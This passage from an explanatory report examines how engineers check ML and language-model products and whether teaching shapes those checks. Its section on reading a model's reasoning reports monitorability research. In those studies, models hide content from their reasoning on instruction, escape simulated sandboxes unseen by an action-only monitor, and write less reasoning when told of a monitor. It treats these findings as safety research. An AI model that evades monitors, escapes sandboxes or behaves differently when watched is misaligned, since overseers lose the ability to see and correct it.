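An engineer who trusted this score would ship the wrong reply. So practitioners also did "vibe checks", reading outputs and noting what they liked and disliked. One of them turned these notes into written criteria, which is close to what courses on evals teach.

After release, many teams rely on monitoring software. According to *Adoption Telemetry* (2026), commercial products record traces, costs, delays, quality grades and users' feedback. These products can show that people are abandoning an agent, but not what kind of failure made them stop using it.

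The release checks described so far give interpretability quite different roles.

| Setting | Role of interpretability | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| Google's 2017 checklist | A few related tests | Tests of data, models, infrastructure and monitoring |
| US banks | Optional under current guidance | Independent review, testing and monitoring |
| News recommenders | No algorithms reported | Manual checks, dashboards and editors |
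| AI agents | No method named | Human review, model judges, rules and live trials |

### Reading a model's reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. For a firm that rents a model, reading this text is often the closest it can get to seeing how the model reached its answer. If the lender's chatbot ignores its price list, an engineer might find a remark in the reasoning that the list looks out of date. The engineer could then change the date on the list and see whether the chatbot starts using the list.

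Developers and safety researchers want to use an agent's reasoning to catch it doing something it shouldn't. *Monitoring Monitorability* found that monitors do better when they read the reasoning than when they see only the agent's actions, and that longer reasoning is usually easier to monitor. The advantage of reading the reasoning may not last.

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests leading models before release. In Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), its researchers report that many of the properties that make agents possible to monitor are weakening, some of them faster than expected. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives these figures:

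- OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved maths problems without writing down any working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The best result from earlier models was about six minutes.
- Recent models were better than older ones at leaving something out of their reasoning when researchers told them to. They still struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words.
- Researchers told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, which restrict what a model can do, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm. The figure for earlier models was below 15%.

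The first result matters most for ordinary products. Looking up a fee is much easier than solving a 40-minute competition problem, so a chatbot could probably do it without written reasoning. Any reasoning it did write might then be unfaithful, meaning that it sounds plausible but has little to do with how the chatbot reached its answer.

The sandbox figure sounds worse than it is. It excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, and across all runs the model escaped about 16 times in 100. The researchers used an early version without its safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. The monitor couldn't see the model's reasoning, so this test provides no evidence on how well reading it works. The tests of hidden reasoning used explicit instructions, and UK AISI has no figures on how often models hide things in normal use.

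Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being watched. In 96% of runs in one evaluation, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being tested, and OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told about a monitor. A firm that reads the reasoning only during release tests could therefore misjudge how the model will behave after release.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models that are better at predicting text can do more without writing down their reasoning, and that some kinds of training can make models better at controlling what they write. The researchers call these imperfect measures, but expect more intelligent models to be harder to monitor through their reasoning.

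Developers now report on monitorability before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a chapter of nearly 30 pages on it, including tests by UK AISI. UK AISI warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood, but it still considers monitoring useful, especially when bad behaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning. It would be sensible for the lender to read the reasoning for clues and keep checking the fees with ordinary code.

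### Does teaching shape these checks?

Engineers' habits match what their courses teach in several ways. Kaggle teaches SHAP for debugging, and engineers have used it for that. Courses on language model products teach people to read outputs and write evals, and teams do both. But the match could have other causes, and none of these studies compares people who took different courses.

In Dhaini and colleagues' interviews, explainability was a main requirement in finance, medicine and recruitment, where laws are strict. News organisations have no comparable duty to explain their article recommendations, and those in the study reported using no interpretability algorithms. Legal requirements may explain this difference, but a wrong medical prediction also does more harm than a poor article recommendation, so firms might check more carefully even without a law. Few people name compliance as a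 goal, though an engineer who makes SHAP plots for a bank's reviewers may call the work debugging.

A bank's reviewers or a company's managers can demand an explanation regardless of what the engineer learned. One research scientist told Bhatt and colleagues that "explainability was strongly advised and marketed by higher-ups". Sometimes explainability became only a formality. Company process can also prevent checks, and ten practitioners in *Results-Actionability Gap* described having to campaign for evaluation work inside their companies.

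Convenience and popularity were the most common reasons for choosing a method in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey. This suggests that tools influence the choice, but their influence is hard to separate from that of teaching, because engineers learn from good documentation and courses help make a method popular. The survey also combined documentation with ease of implementation in one answer, so its results don't show how many people chose a method because they had learned it from a good tutorial.

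One news organisation's data science team had four people, who had to be generalists. Participants who were open to explanations said they didn't have them because of other priorities, data infrastructure and lack of time. But they were mainly talking about explanations for readers, so this is weaker evidence about why engineers debug by hand.

In 17 of Pan and colleagues' 20 case studies, the teams used closed models, whose weights they could not inspect. That rules out most mechanistic interpretability, regardless of what the engineers had studied, but they could still change a chatbot's inputs and watch its answers. Lack of access also can't explain the newsrooms' practices, because most teams there built their own recommenders and could have tried feature attribution.

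The newsrooms provide the best hint that people's ideas about explanations matter too. When Kareem and colleagues asked about explainable AI, many participants talked about messages for users, like those on Netflix. People who think of explanations as something for customers may not consider using them for debugging. A course like Becker's could change that, but the researchers don't report what was studied by the participants, who may have picked up the idea from other recommendation products.

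Pan and colleagues advertised their survey partly through an online course on agents at UC Berkeley, so they could perhaps have learned more by comparing people who had taken the course with people who had not. However, keen students may differ from other engineers in many ways.

A better test would be to follow engineers who change jobs. Someone who moves from a bank to a newsroom keeps their training but leaves behind the bank's reviewers and the lending laws. If such people keep using SHAP, their training or experience probably matters. They probably used it because of the bank's rules if they stop within a few months.

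### From firms back to courses

There is clearer evidence that research on practice influences teaching. Carnegie Mellon's lecturers cite Bhatt and colleagues' interviews in their course, and Semenova, one of the researchers behind the 2026 survey, assigns studies of practitioners to students. This research may not be why Carnegie Mellon's lecturers put debugging first, since they could already have held that view.

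Google Cloud's exam for machine learning engineers may be another example. One organisation that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed could measure how much each feature was changing after release, but wanted to compare this with how much each feature affected the model. Google's exam now lists changes in feature attributions as a problem to watch for. Probably, firms wanted such a tool, software companies built it, and the exam then covered the product.

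The history of evals is harder to trace. Husain and Shankar began teaching their course in 2025, when many of the teams in Pan and colleagues' survey already had agents in use, so the course can't account for the whole practice. Andrew Ng was teaching engineers to count errors in 2017. Some of those agents' builders may have learned the habit from his course, and others may have worked it out themselves after reading bad replies.
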